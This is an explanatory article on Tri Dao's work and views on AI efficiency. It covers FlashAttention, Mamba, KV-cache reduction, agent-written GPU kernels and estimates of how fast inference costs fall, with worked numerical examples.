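# Tri Dao on algorithmic efficiency, AI compute and the pace of AI progress

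## What does Tri Dao say about efficiency and AI progress?

Tri Dao is a computer scientist who works on making AI models cheaper to train and run. He is an assistant professor at Princeton University and chief scientist of Together AI, a company that runs openly downloadable AI models for paying customers. Researchers know him mainly as a co-author of FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, the central operation in today's language models, and of Mamba, a model design that doesn't use attention. In general, he argues that better algorithms and better use of hardware multiply what each dollar of computing buys.

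He has a commercial stake in that claim, because his employer, Together AI, can cut its prices or keep the difference when output gets cheaper to produce. The company's product page, *Serverless Inference*, advertises speeds up to 2.75 times faster, "powered by our in-house research". Dao gave other reasons for joining. On Latent Space's *FlashAttention 2*, a July 2023 podcast episode from his first week at the company, he praised its openness with models and datasets. He also welcomed Meta's release of the Llama 2 model, because he did not want decision-making power to be concentrated in a few companies.

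Dao's argument uses several technical terms. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks about the size of a short word. Most large models are Transformers, a design from 2017. Their core operation, attention, compares each token with the others in the text, so doubling the text's length roughly quadruples the computation for attention. These models usually run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number it performs per second. No program reaches a chip's peak speed, and the share it does reach is its utilisation. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as attention, on a GPU.

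Training sets a model's internal numbers, and inference is running the trained model to produce output. During inference, a Transformer stores data about every earlier token in a KV cache and rereads it for each new token it generates. The cache grows with the text and fills the GPU's memory, which limits how many users one GPU can serve at once.

### Intelligence per dollar

At Hot Chips, the yearly August conference on processor design, Dao (2025), in *DSL for GPU Kernels & Automatic Kernel Authoring with LLMs*, put his claim into a formula:

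intelligence per dollar = intelligence per FLOP × FLOP per dollar

He labelled intelligence per FLOP "algorithm & data efficiency" and FLOP per dollar "hardware efficiency". Hardware efficiency depends on what a chip costs, how fast it is and how much of its speed a program uses.

Savings from better kernels and better models multiply, as an example with invented but realistic numbers shows. At 40% utilisation, a GPU with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that rents for $2 an hour delivers 7.2 × 10¹⁷ useful FLOP per dollar, so a job of 7.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP costs $1,000. If better kernels raise utilisation to 60%, the buyer gets 1.5 times the useful FLOP per dollar and the cost falls to $667. If a new model then does the same job with half the FLOP, the cost falls to $333. Together, the two changes give the buyer three times the result per dollar from the same chip at the same rent.

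Forecasters use their own terms for the model's share of that gain. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the FLOP needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Many estimates of it also include the effect of better data, as Dao's label does. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. For example, a laboratory that halves the FLOP it needs doubles its effective compute with the same chips.

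The formula is useful for bookkeeping, but it is true by definition because FLOP cancels out. It also leaves "intelligence" without a unit, which matters more for training than for inference. Three times the result in inference can mean three answers for the price of one. But in training, capability grows much more slowly than computation, so a laboratory that gets three times as much out of its budget does not get a model three times as capable.

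Kernels affect FLOP per dollar. FlashAttention gives the same output as ordinary attention, so it makes a model faster but not more capable. In *FlashAttention*, a 2023 slide deck, Dao compared the two on the same task. His kernel did 13% more arithmetic, 75.2 billion FLOP against 66.6 billion, because it recalculates some intermediate results that the standard version stores. But it moved only 4.4 gigabytes to and from the GPU's main memory, against 40.3, and finished in 7.3 milliseconds, against 41.7. At a fixed GPU rental price, FLOP per dollar was therefore about 6.5 times as high and the result per FLOP about 11% lower, which made the result per dollar 5.7 times as high. Attention is only part of a model, and Dao reported a twofold speedup for the whole training run of a GPT-3-style model.

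An architecture, the overall design of a model, can need fewer FLOP for the same quality. It can also suit the chip better, for instance by keeping a small fixed-size memory instead of a Transformer's growing KV cache. Improving one can worsen the other, as Dao learned from his own early work.

### From FLOP counts to inference

Before FlashAttention, Dao spent a few years on approximate attention, which in theory saves a lot of computation by skipping some of the comparisons between tokens. People who trained large models told him they seldom used such methods. He told Latent Space he was surprised to find that the methods often ran no faster. He had expected running time to track the number of FLOP, but attention spent most of its time reading and writing memory, which a FLOP count leaves out. In the terms of his later formula, approximate attention needed fewer FLOP but also got fewer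 FLOP per dollar, which cancelled the saving, and it lost some quality.

In the same interview, Dao discussed the "hardware lottery", researcher Sara Hooker's term for how an idea can win because it suits the available chips. He said there was a software lottery too. Engineers had by then spent six years making Transformers run well, and chip makers and library writers optimised for what was popular, so a rival design started far behind. He said he could not scale up some architectures that interested him because they suited the hardware poorly, and that he was not sure of a good solution. The best candidate he could name was better compilers, which translate one piece of code for many kinds of chip.

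That is slightly at odds with something he said the same year in Imbue's *Tri Dao, Stanford*, an interview from the end of his doctorate. He said there were many paths to a strong language model, and that as long as an architecture was reasonable and hardware-efficient, and had lots of compute and data behind it, "the model would just do well". Hardware efficiency is the most important condition here, because an architecture that loses the hardware lottery does not meet it, however good the idea. In 2023 the designs that met it were mostly Transformers.

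Dao had some evidence that other designs could match Transformers. He reported results for H3, a model built mainly on state-space layers, which carry a compressed summary of the past from token to token. A 1.3-billion-parameter H3 with two attention layers reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better) of 6.0 on a standard body of text, against 6.2 for a Transformer of the same size. At 2.7 billion parameters the figures were 5.4 and 5.7. These models are small by present standards, and the two attention layers make H3 a hybrid. That is roughly what Dao was betting on, since he told Imbue that alternatives might in two to three years have a shot at "augmenting" the Transformer in some settings, not at replacing it. He was optimistic about using recurrent networks, the older family with a fixed-size memory, to serve many requests at once, but said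 nobody had yet validated this at scale. Meanwhile he kept making attention faster, and acknowledged that he was pursuing both approaches.

One of Dao's predictions from 2023 has not held up. He told Latent Space that reasoning was an unsolved problem, and that much more capable models would need an architecture with an explicit reasoning module. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 improved reasoning without a separate module. Sequoia Capital, introducing an interview with three OpenAI researchers, said the company had taught language models to reason better by thinking longer. The model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The gain came from training and from more computation when the model is used, which researchers call test-time compute.

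This miss made another of his forecasts look better. In 2023 he had told Imbue to expect effort to shift towards inference. In the abstract of an April 2025 talk at Harvard, *Model Architecture Design for Modern Hardware*, Dao (2025) wrote that "inference efficiency now drives progress in AI", and he credited test-time compute. If a model answers better when it generates more tokens first, cheaper tokens allow better answers on the same budget. Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train such models, also requires them to generate huge numbers of trial answers, so cheap inference lowers the cost of training too.

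"Drives" is still a strong word, because Dao's abstract doesn't measure how much progress comes from inference efficiency and how much from bigger training runs or better data. *How to Build Agents to Generate Kernels for Faster LLMs*, a NeurIPS tutorial from late 2025, put inference at an estimated 80% of AI's electricity use. That share is a good reason to work on inference efficiency, but it doesn't show that inference is the main source of new capability.

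Dao said that architectures that avoid attention's quadratic scaling need a large state, expressive updates to that state, and algorithms that suit the hardware. The state is the model's fixed-size summary of the text so far. If it is too small, the model loses details, and if the rule for updating it is too simple, the model cannot select well what to keep. Improving either takes more computation, which is why good kernels are needed. Dao's emphasis had changed since 2023, when he was mostly asking whether attention was necessary at all.

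In a September 2025 podcast, Dao discussed whether Transformers are enough to reach AI at the level of human experts, and at what cost. The technology outlet 36Kr published a translation under a headline that may overstate his view of Transformers. His formula suggests why he would consider cost, since a Transformer might reach a given level and still be the wrong design if another design reaches it for a tenth of the money. He also put the fall in the cost of inference at a hundredfold.

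These claims are all about engineering and cost. In these talks, Dao does not discuss compute thresholds (amounts of training FLOP above which a law or policy places duties on a model's developer), export controls on chips, or when advanced AI will arrive.

### AI-written kernels

Good kernels are scarce because they take a long time to write. In 2023 Dao hoped that within a year or two compilers would spare people the "couple months" of hand-coding that a kernel like FlashAttention took. Two years later he still showed a steep trade-off between effort and speed. Some kernels are limited by moving data (memory-bound) and others by arithmetic (compute-bound).

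| Tool | Speed on memory-bound kernels | Speed on compute-bound kernels | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| torch.compile (automatic, one line of code) | about 90% of the best | about 70–80% | hours to days |
| Triton (a simplified kernel language) | about 90% | about 80–90% | days to weeks |
| CuTe-DSL (full control of the chip, from Python) | 100% | 100% | weeks to months |

In August 2025 Dao did not think AI could write kernels at the level of the bottom row. If it could, the weeks and months would matter much less. He rated model-written kernels correct and fast for simple work, such as adding two arrays or summing a row. He marked everything harder "incorrect", from medium-difficulty memory-bound kernels up to anything that used tensor cores, the GPU's dedicated matrix-multiplication units. AI was already useful to human experts, though, and in the September podcast he estimated that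 it made him about 1.5 times as productive, so that three days' work took two.

The rating was soon out of date. Dao had pointed to KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing tasks, as the test to watch. Within months, PyTorch's *KernelFalcon* reported an agent system (a language model that plans, runs code and corrects itself) with correct solutions to all 250. Those solutions were not necessarily fast, but follow-up work in PyTorch's *KernelAgent* achieved an average speedup of 1.56 times over torch.compile's default setting on the benchmark's 100 first-level tasks.

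A contest at MLSys 2026, a conference on machine-learning systems, was a harder test. The organisers received 245 submissions and judged the kernels on correctness and speed on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*, describe how their University of Washington team won the linear-attention track with an entry that agents produced alone. The agents first wrote a correct version in Triton, ported it to CUDA, Nvidia's lower-level language, then measured which parts were slow and rewrote them. Another entry, for which a human gave one-sentence hints such as "use tensor cores here", placed second. No human on the team wrote or edited kernel code for either entry. The team also came third in a track on sparse attention. Both tracks concerned alternatives to full attention, and their inclusion among the contest's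 serving workloads gives some support to Dao's 2023 bet on augmenting the Transformer.

Agents have since produced faster kernels than Dao's own. The Agent Stack's *The Best GPU Kernels Are No Longer Written by Humans* describes a system called AVO whose attention kernels were up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, the newest version of his kernel. In November 2026 his company launched Together Compiler, which uses agents to rewrite and merge the kernels in a model. Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* reports that the compiler ran a small Llama model at 2,118 tokens a second on a Blackwell GPU, compared with 1,649 for the company's best hand-written megakernel, a single kernel that runs the whole model.

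Human experts are still involved in the process. At the conference that hosted the contest, the speaker in MLSys' *When AI Starts Writing Systems Code* warned that very few AI-generated kernels are reliable enough for production without significant supervision. Cross (2026) reported in *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI* that an engineer must sign off on every change Together AI's agents make, which suggests the company agrees.

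Researchers disagree about what the agents need. Dao listed expert-level data, tool use and good abstractions, meaning layers of code that hide the chip's details, as Triton does. He called the right abstraction for a language model an open problem. A year later, his former doctoral adviser, Ré, took the opposite view in a paper with Sul, *Retire the Abstractions* (Sul and Ré, 2026). They describe building a new megakernel with agents and no such layer, and they expect kernel languages to start falling out of use within about a year. By their account, fast matrix multiplication, which fell in Dao's "incorrect" class because it runs on tensor cores, is nearly automatic given the right prompt, but a megakernel is not. Whoever writes the prompt must also know which instructions the chip should use, and Sul and Ré relied on reference implementations and error tolerances they already had. They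 concede that ten teams with ten bespoke kernels would have ten separate sets of bugs. Ye, Huang and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) are closer to Dao's position in *CAKE*, where they design the compiler and the agent together.

In PodRocket's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, two researchers debated how much performance is left to gain. Dan Fu, a FlashAttention co-author and colleague of Dao's, argued that poor utilisation still wastes a great deal of it. Tim Dettmers argued that physical limits, such as limits on moving data, constrain progress. The results above suggest that the remaining gains depend on how much work has already gone into optimising the code. Against the most heavily tuned code on Nvidia chips, agents gained 10.5% and 28%. On AMD's MI355X, Cross reported up to 3.7 times more tokens per GPU from Together Compiler. Kamahori and colleagues found the same pattern with VibeServe, their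 system for generating all the software that serves a model. It only matched the standard packages on a mainstream setup but ran 1.69 to 6.27 times faster on unusual ones. These figures are not exactly comparable because the baselines differ. The hardware also limits further gains, since a compute-bound kernel that already runs at 70% of a chip's peak can speed up by at most 1.43 times unless its arithmetic changes.

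If the pattern holds, making kernels easier to write matters most for the chips and architectures that engineers have neglected, which lost the lottery Dao described in 2023. A researcher with an unusual new design could find out whether it can compete without first needing years of other people's engineering.

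## How do kernels and architectures get more from the same chip?

A GPU can do arithmetic far faster than it can fetch numbers from memory. FlashAttention speeds up a model by rewriting the kernel so that the same calculation moves less data. Mamba changes the model itself so that there is less data to move.

### FlashAttention

In attention, each token has three vectors (lists of numbers), called its query, key and value. The model multiplies a token's query with the keys of the other tokens, which gives one score per pair. A function called softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides by the row's total, so the scores become positive weights that sum to one. The token's output is the average of the values under those weights. With all the vectors stacked into matrices Q, K and V:

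S = QKᵀ, P = softmax(S), O = PV

For N tokens, S and P each have N × N entries. At 16,384 tokens and 2 bytes per number, each matrix takes 537 MB for a single attention head, and a model runs many heads in parallel in every layer. That head's queries, keys, values and outputs take only 17 MB in total if each vector has 128 numbers (the head dimension).

Standard code wrote S to the GPU's main memory, read it back to calculate the softmax, wrote P, and read that back to multiply it by V. On the A100, the Nvidia chip in the original experiments, main memory holds 40 to 80 GB and delivers 1.5 to 2 TB per second. The chip also has faster memory beside its arithmetic units, which delivers about 19 TB per second, but each of its 108 processors has only 192 KB of it.

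In 2022 Dao and four co-authors introduced a kernel that keeps S and P out of main memory. It cuts Q, K and V into blocks that fit in the fast memory, a technique called tiling. It then calculates one small square of S at a time, uses it immediately and discards it.

The softmax makes this difficult, because it needs the total of a whole row and the kernel has only one block at a time. An "online" softmax solves this by keeping three things for each row: the largest score so far, the running total of the weights and the running output. The kernel subtracts the largest score before taking exponentials to prevent overflow. If a later block contains a larger score, the kernel scales down the running total and output to match.

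Suppose a row has the scores 1, 3 and 5, with matching values 10, 20 and 40, and the third score is in a second block. The example uses powers of 2 to keep the numbers simple.

1. In the first block the largest score is 3. The weights are 2⁻² = 0.25 and 2⁰ = 1, so the total is 1.25 and the output is 0.25 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 22.5.
2. In the second block the largest score rises to 5, so the kernel multiplies both old figures by 2³⁻⁵ = 0.25. It then adds the new token, which has weight 1. The total is 0.3125 + 1 = 1.3125 and the output is 5.625 + 40 = 45.625.
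3. The kernel divides at the end: 45.625 / 1.3125 = 34.76.

Calculating the whole row at once gives (2 × 10 + 8 × 20 + 32 × 40) / 42, which is also 34.76. FlashAttention is exact in this sense, apart from rounding.

Training also has a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model's internal numbers and needs S and P again. FlashAttention saves only the output and the row totals, and recalculates S and P block by block. This recalculation accounts for the 13% extra arithmetic in Dao's comparison.

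The extra memory that attention needs now grows in proportion to N instead of N². The number of operations and the memory traffic both still grow quadratically, but the traffic has a much smaller constant. It grows as N²d²/M, compared with N² for standard attention, where d is the head dimension and M is how many numbers the fast memory holds. With d = 64 and M = 50,000, d²/M is about 0.08. Dao and his co-authors also proved that no exact method can improve on this growth rate of memory traffic for every size of fast memory.

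In the 2022 paper, exact FlashAttention was up to 3 times as fast as standard attention at common text lengths, and up to 7.6 times as fast on the attention step of GPT-2. A block-sparse version, which skips some comparisons and so is not exact, was 2 to 4 times as fast as exact FlashAttention. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, puts the exact kernel at 2 to 3 times the speed of standard PyTorch code.

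The savings also let researchers train on longer texts, which improved the models. GPT-2's perplexity improved by 0.7 with longer context. A Transformer scored better than chance for the first time on Path-X, a test with sequences of 16,000 tokens, at 61.4%.

### FlashAttention-4

New chips keep changing which part of the calculation is slow. FlashAttention-2 (2023) spread the work on a long text over more of the GPU. FlashAttention-3 (2024) was written for Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip, and moves data and does arithmetic at the same time. Modular, which makes AI programming tools, lists it at 740 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second), or 75% of the chip's peak, and up to twice as fast as FlashAttention-2. FlashAttention-3 does not run on the newer B200, a Blackwell chip.

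*FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, March 2026), with Dao as senior author, redesigns FlashAttention for Blackwell chips such as the B200. The B200's tensor cores do 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, compared with 10¹⁵ for the H100. But each processor on the B200 calculates exponentials and reads its fast memory no faster than one on the H100.

The kernel works on tiles of 128 queries by 128 keys, with a head dimension of 128. One B200 processor can do 8,192 FLOP of matrix multiplication per clock cycle, but only 16 exponentials.

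- One matrix multiplication takes 2 × 128 × 128 × 128 = 4,194,304 FLOP. Divided by 8,192, that is 512 cycles.
- The softmax needs 128 × 128 = 16,384 exponentials. Divided by 16, that is 1,024 cycles.

The table gives the cycles per tile on a B200. Each tile needs two matrix multiplications, QKᵀ and PV, which together take 1,024 cycles, the same as the exponentials. The two figures Dao put side by side at Hot Chips can make the exponentials look twice as slow, because the matrix figure covers only one multiplication. On the H100, the two multiplications would take 2,048 cycles, so the exponentials could easily run in that time.

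| Resource | Forward pass | Backward pass | Backward pass with paired thread blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 1,024 | 2,560 | 2,560 |
| Exponentials | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Fast-memory traffic | 768 | 3,328 | 2,688 |

If a B200 ran the steps of attention's forward pass one after another, its tensor cores would be idle at least half the time. FlashAttention-4 therefore alternates between two tiles, multiplying matrices for one while calculating exponentials for the other.

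The kernel also calculates some of the exponentials in software, on general arithmetic units that would otherwise be mostly idle. It splits 2ˣ into a whole-number power, which only requires changing the exponent bits of the stored number, and a fractional power, which it approximates with a short polynomial. It does this for 10 to 25% of the entries, since doing more would use up the processor's registers. Moving a quarter of the exponentials to software would cut the exponential unit's time from 1,024 cycles to 768. The polynomial is about 600 times less accurate than the hardware in 32-bit arithmetic, but rounding the result to 16 bits introduces a much larger error than either method does.

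FlashAttention-4 also reduces the work in the online softmax. Earlier versions corrected the old totals whenever a larger score appeared. FlashAttention-4 does so only if the correction would exceed a factor of 256, and otherwise keeps using the old maximum. The final division still gives the right answer because the output and the total carry the same scaling. According to Dao's slides, this change skips 90% of the corrections.

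The backward pass has five matrix multiplications, but its main bottleneck is fast-memory traffic, which takes 30% more cycles than the multiplications. Blackwell lets two thread blocks (groups of threads that share fast memory) carry out one multiplication together, with each loading half of one input. The traffic then takes 5% more cycles than the multiplications. Pairing the blocks also halves the number of slow additions they make to the same place in main memory.

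The *FlashAttention-4* paper reports a top speed of 1,613 TFLOP/s for attention alone, and Dao's blog post of the same name reports 1,605. Both put this at about 71% of the chip's peak. On attention, the kernel was up to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, Nvidia's library of tuned kernels, and up to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton version. Zadouri and colleagues averaged ten runs, using 16-bit numbers, texts of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens and 32,000 tokens per batch.

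Dao's team helped Nvidia add the techniques to cuDNN, and the latest version now performs about as well as FlashAttention-4. That helps users more than a lasting lead over Nvidia would have, since cuDNN users get the speed without switching kernels. PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* describes a tool that lets researchers build unusual kinds of attention on top of the new kernel, with speedups of 1.2 to 3.2 times over the tool's Triton version on compute-bound work.

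### How much speed is left?

A kernel that runs at 71% utilisation can be made at most 1 / 0.71 = 1.41 times as fast. AI agents have already found part of that gain, a speedup of up to 10.5%, as the previous section described. Larger gains need fewer operations, lower precision or a different chip. Some of FlashAttention-4's tricks may matter less on newer hardware, since the B300 calculates exponentials twice as fast as the B200.

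Attention is also only part of the work. Suppose it takes 30% of a training step and a new kernel doubles its speed. The step then takes 0.70 + 0.30 / 2 = 0.85 of the old time, so training is 1.18 times as fast. Raising attention's utilisation from 71% to 100% would make the same step only 1.10 times as fast. Even if attention took no time, the step would be only 1.43 times as fast. Attention's share of the step rises with longer texts, because its arithmetic grows quadratically with text length.

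These limits apply to training and to reading a prompt, where the GPU handles many tokens at once. Generating text is different because the model rereads the whole KV cache for each new token. Ordinary attention does only about 1 FLOP per byte read, while an H100 can do about 295 in the time it takes to fetch a byte. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (Zadouri, Strauss and Dao, 2025) cites measurements of GPU utilisation as low as 7% during generation. A better kernel can't fix much of this because the model still has to read the cache, so the remedy is to change the architecture to make the cache smaller.

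### Shrinking the KV cache

A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128 stores a key and a value in each head of each layer. At 2 bytes per number, one token takes

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

or about 0.33 MB. At 100,000 tokens the cache is 33 GB, for a single user. An H100 has 80 GB of memory and would need about 10 milliseconds just to read that cache, so it could not generate more than about 100 tokens a second for this user even if everything else were free. Serving more users at once doesn't help, since each has a separate cache.

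These are the dimensions of Llama-3-70B, a 2024 Meta model whose cache is already reduced. The model has 64 query heads, and in the original Transformer design each would have its own keys and values. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) puts the cache for that design at 336 GB for 128,000 tokens, more than four H100s can hold. Llama uses grouped-query attention, in which eight query heads share one key-value head, which makes the cache eight times smaller. Sharing a single key-value head among all the query heads would shrink it further but reduce the model's quality.

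The Chinese company DeepSeek instead uses latent attention. For each token, each layer stores one compressed vector of 512 numbers, plus 64 for the token's position, and all the heads draw their keys and values from it. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives a cache size of 70 KB per token for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 327 KB for Qwen-2.5 72B, which uses grouped attention.

Zadouri, Strauss and Dao proposed two more designs. Grouped-tied attention uses the same stored vector as the value and as half of the key, which nearly halves a grouped cache. In DeepSeek's method, when several GPUs share a model, each needs a full copy of the compressed vector, so adding GPUs doesn't shrink the cache on each one. Grouped latent attention splits the vector into two heads, so each of two GPUs can keep roughly half. For the 80-layer example, the designs compare as follows.

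| Design | Numbers stored per token and layer | Cache per token | Cache at 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrouped, 64 key-value heads | 16,384 | 2.62 MB | 262 GB |
| Grouped, 8 key-value heads | 2,048 | 0.33 MB | 33 GB |
| Grouped-tied, 8 heads | 1,088 | 0.17 MB | 17 GB |
| Latent | 576 | 0.09 MB | 9 GB |

The savings seem to reduce quality only slightly, at least in small models. The team trained 1.47-billion-parameter models on 50 billion tokens each. Grouped-tied attention reached a perplexity of 10.13, against 10.20 for grouped attention with nearly twice the cache, and both averaged 60.2% on seven benchmarks. Grouped latent attention averaged 60.0% and DeepSeek's version 59.1%. In a separate speed test on eight H100s, with a 236-billion-parameter model and 64 simultaneous requests, grouped latent attention had up to twice the throughput of DeepSeek's design. That test did not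 measure quality, so it is still unknown whether the new designs match the old ones in very large models.

### Mamba and hybrids

All of these caches still grow with the text. Mamba, which Dao developed with Albert Gu, has no cache. Each layer keeps a fixed-size state h and updates it for each token:

hₜ = αₜhₜ₋₁ + γₜBₜxₜ, yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Here xₜ is the new token's input and yₜ is the layer's output. The factor αₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, and Bₜ and Cₜ control what it writes to the state and reads from it. The model calculates all three from the current token, so it can learn to keep a name and forget a filler word. A state of 128 × 128 numbers at 4 bytes each takes 65,536 bytes, however long the text is. One key-value head in the example above needs more than that once the text exceeds 128 tokens.

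The newest version is Mamba-3. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, with Dao and Gu as senior authors, made three changes to the update:

- It blends in the previous token's input as well as the current one, which approximates the underlying equation more accurately.
- It uses complex numbers, which let the state rotate as well as shrink. To track whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, a model can turn its state by half a circle at each one. Mamba-2 can only shrink its state and did no better than guessing on this task, while Mamba-3 scored 100%.
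- An optional version, called MIMO, does up to four times as much arithmetic on the state each time it reads it. Mamba generation uses only about 2.5 operations per byte, so the extra arithmetic takes hardly any extra time.

Counting FLOP is also misleading for MIMO, which needs more FLOP but makes Mamba-3 a better model at about the same speed. At 1.5 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, Mamba-3 averaged 57.6% on standard benchmarks with MIMO and 56.4% without it, compared with 55.7% for Mamba-2 and 55.4% for a Transformer.

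Mamba-3's speed advantage grows with sequence length. At 512 tokens, Mamba-3 without MIMO took about as long to read a prompt and generate text as Llama-3.2-1B, a Transformer of similar size. It was 1.7 times as fast at 4,096 tokens and 6.9 times as fast at 16,384. The advantage came entirely from generation, as the Transformer read the prompt faster at every length tested.

However, a fixed-size state cannot hold everything, and pure Mamba models are worse than Transformers at looking things up. Lahoti and colleagues tested this on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. On SWDE and FDA, two tests of extracting facts from loosely structured documents, Mamba-3 scored 28.5% and 23.4%, against 48.9% and 58.4% for the Transformer. On TQA, a question-answering test, the gap was only three points. *Gated KalmaNet*, an Amazon paper, also says that pure state-space models do worse than attention in many settings,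 especially on long texts.

Adding a few attention layers largely fixes this. With one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers, the scores on the two extraction tests rose to 58.5% and 65.9%, above the Transformer's. A variant with an added normalisation step scored only 52.4% on FDA but did much better on texts longer than those it had trained on. Lahoti and colleagues expect layers like Mamba-3's to be used mainly in hybrids. In the 80-layer example, keeping attention in one layer out of six would cut the grouped cache from 33 GB to about 5.5 GB, plus the fixed states of the other layers.

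Large models now use this design. In Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family, most of the layers that pass information between tokens are Mamba-2 layers. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports 3.3 times the throughput of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a Transformer of similar size, with 8,000 tokens in and 16,000 out. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model with five times the throughput of other leading open models at similar accuracy. Not all of that gain comes from Mamba, since Ultra also uses a new way of activating only part of the model for each token and predicts several tokens at once. But the result shows that hybrids work at scale, which was unknown when Dao bet on them in 2023.

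Hybrids have their own bottleneck. At each step, a Mamba layer reads its whole state from main memory, changes it slightly and writes it back. *ReplaySSM*, a 2026 post on Dao's website, found that these updates were the slowest part of a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model for texts of up to 100,000 tokens, at a batch size of 256. It attributes this partly to engineers having spent far more effort on attention kernels. The ReplaySSM kernel keeps the last few inputs in a small buffer and writes the full state back only when the buffer is full, which roughly halves the memory traffic and leaves the output unchanged apart from rounding. On Nemotron models, the new kernel was 1.43 to 1.84 times as fast as the old one, but generation as a whole was only 1.20 to 1.48 times as fast, because the other layers ran as before. Nvidia has since adopted the method in a newer hybrid, described in *Nemotron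 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

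## How much of the fall in AI costs comes from better algorithms?

In his September 2025 podcast interview, Dao said that the cost of inference had fallen about a hundredfold since ChatGPT launched in November 2022. He thought it could fall another tenfold through specialised hardware, better kernels and sparser models, which use only some of their parameters (internal numbers) for each token.

Both are round numbers from a conversation, and both are about running models, not training them. Everything on his list makes a token cheaper to produce, so he most likely meant the cost per token. The cost of a correct answer can change by a different amount. If each token costs a tenth as much but a reasoning model writes five times as many, the answer costs half as much as before.

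A hundredfold fall over 2.8 years is about 5.2 times a year. At that pace, the next tenfold would take about 17 months.

### How providers make tokens cheaper

Besides better kernels and smaller caches, providers use quantisation, mixture of experts and speculative decoding.

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 35 GB at 4 bits. Most of the time in generation goes to reading memory, so reading a quarter of the bytes can make it up to four times as fast, though coarser rounding can reduce quality.

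A mixture-of-experts model splits part of a layer into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in a layer and uses 8 for each token, plus one that every token passes through. All the experts still take up memory, but the model does far fewer FLOP per token than if it used every expert.

In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model has to read its parameters from memory either way, so checking five tokens takes barely longer than generating one. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and generates the next token itself, without changing the quality of the output.

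Suppose the draft model guesses four tokens, each guess takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model, and the large model accepts each guess with 80% probability. Each round of guessing and checking then yields 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = 3.36 tokens on average and takes 1.2 times as long as a pass of the large model alone, so generation is 2.8 times as fast. At 50% acceptance, it is 1.6 times as fast. At 10%, it is slightly slower than without a draft model.

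Acceptance falls when users start asking for something the draft model has not seen. Together AI's *AdapTive-LeArning Speculator System (ATLAS)* (2025) describes a product that deals with this by pairing a large, fixed draft model with a small one that keeps learning from live traffic. A controller decides which to trust and how far ahead to guess. The company advertises two speedups for it:

- 2.65 times compares ATLAS with standard decoding, which has no draft model.
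- "Up to 4x" compares the company's whole set of optimisations, including quantisation, with an untuned 8-bit version of DeepSeek-V3.1. Speed rose from 105 to 501 tokens a second, which is actually 4.8 times.

If both figures describe the same DeepSeek test, the optimisations other than speculative decoding contributed a speedup of about 1.8 times. Together AI ran the tests itself, on four B200s that served one request at a time, after ATLAS had fully adapted to the test traffic. The tests show how much sooner a single user gets an answer, but they are weaker evidence about cost, because a provider with many simultaneous users has less idle computing capacity to use on guesses that may turn out wrong.

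Even the largest companies still seem to find big savings. The Information reported in 2026 that OpenAI engineers had told colleagues they could more than halve the cost of inference with newly discovered optimisations. The report relied on one unnamed person, and it is unclear which techniques OpenAI used.

### Testing the hundredfold claim

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the price of running a model on a benchmark instead of its price per token. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest per-token price any provider charged, then estimated how fast this total fell for models with the same score. Their main results cover only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

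To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, so competition should keep prices close to the cost of running them. They then divided the fall in these prices by the fall in hardware prices. The table gives the yearly fall in price as a factor, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, net of hardware prices |
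|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | too few models | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize the last column as about 3 times a year. Over 2.8 years that compounds to about 22-fold, which leaves a factor of about 4.6 in Dao's hundredfold to be explained by other causes. Cheaper hardware, at the rate they assume, accounts for a factor of 2.7. The remaining factor of 1.7 could be thinner profit margins or just error in a round number.

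Dao's total is plausible, since a 5.3-fold fall each year on the science questions compounds to 107-fold over 2.8 years. The part due to algorithms is much less certain. Its interval on the same benchmark runs from 3-fold to 210-fold over the same period, so algorithms could explain all of the fall or only a small part of it. The estimate also depends on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models, even those that were never the best value, they found no fall in the price of a given science score after adjusting for hardware. They suggest that developers of those models were optimising for other things, such as speed.

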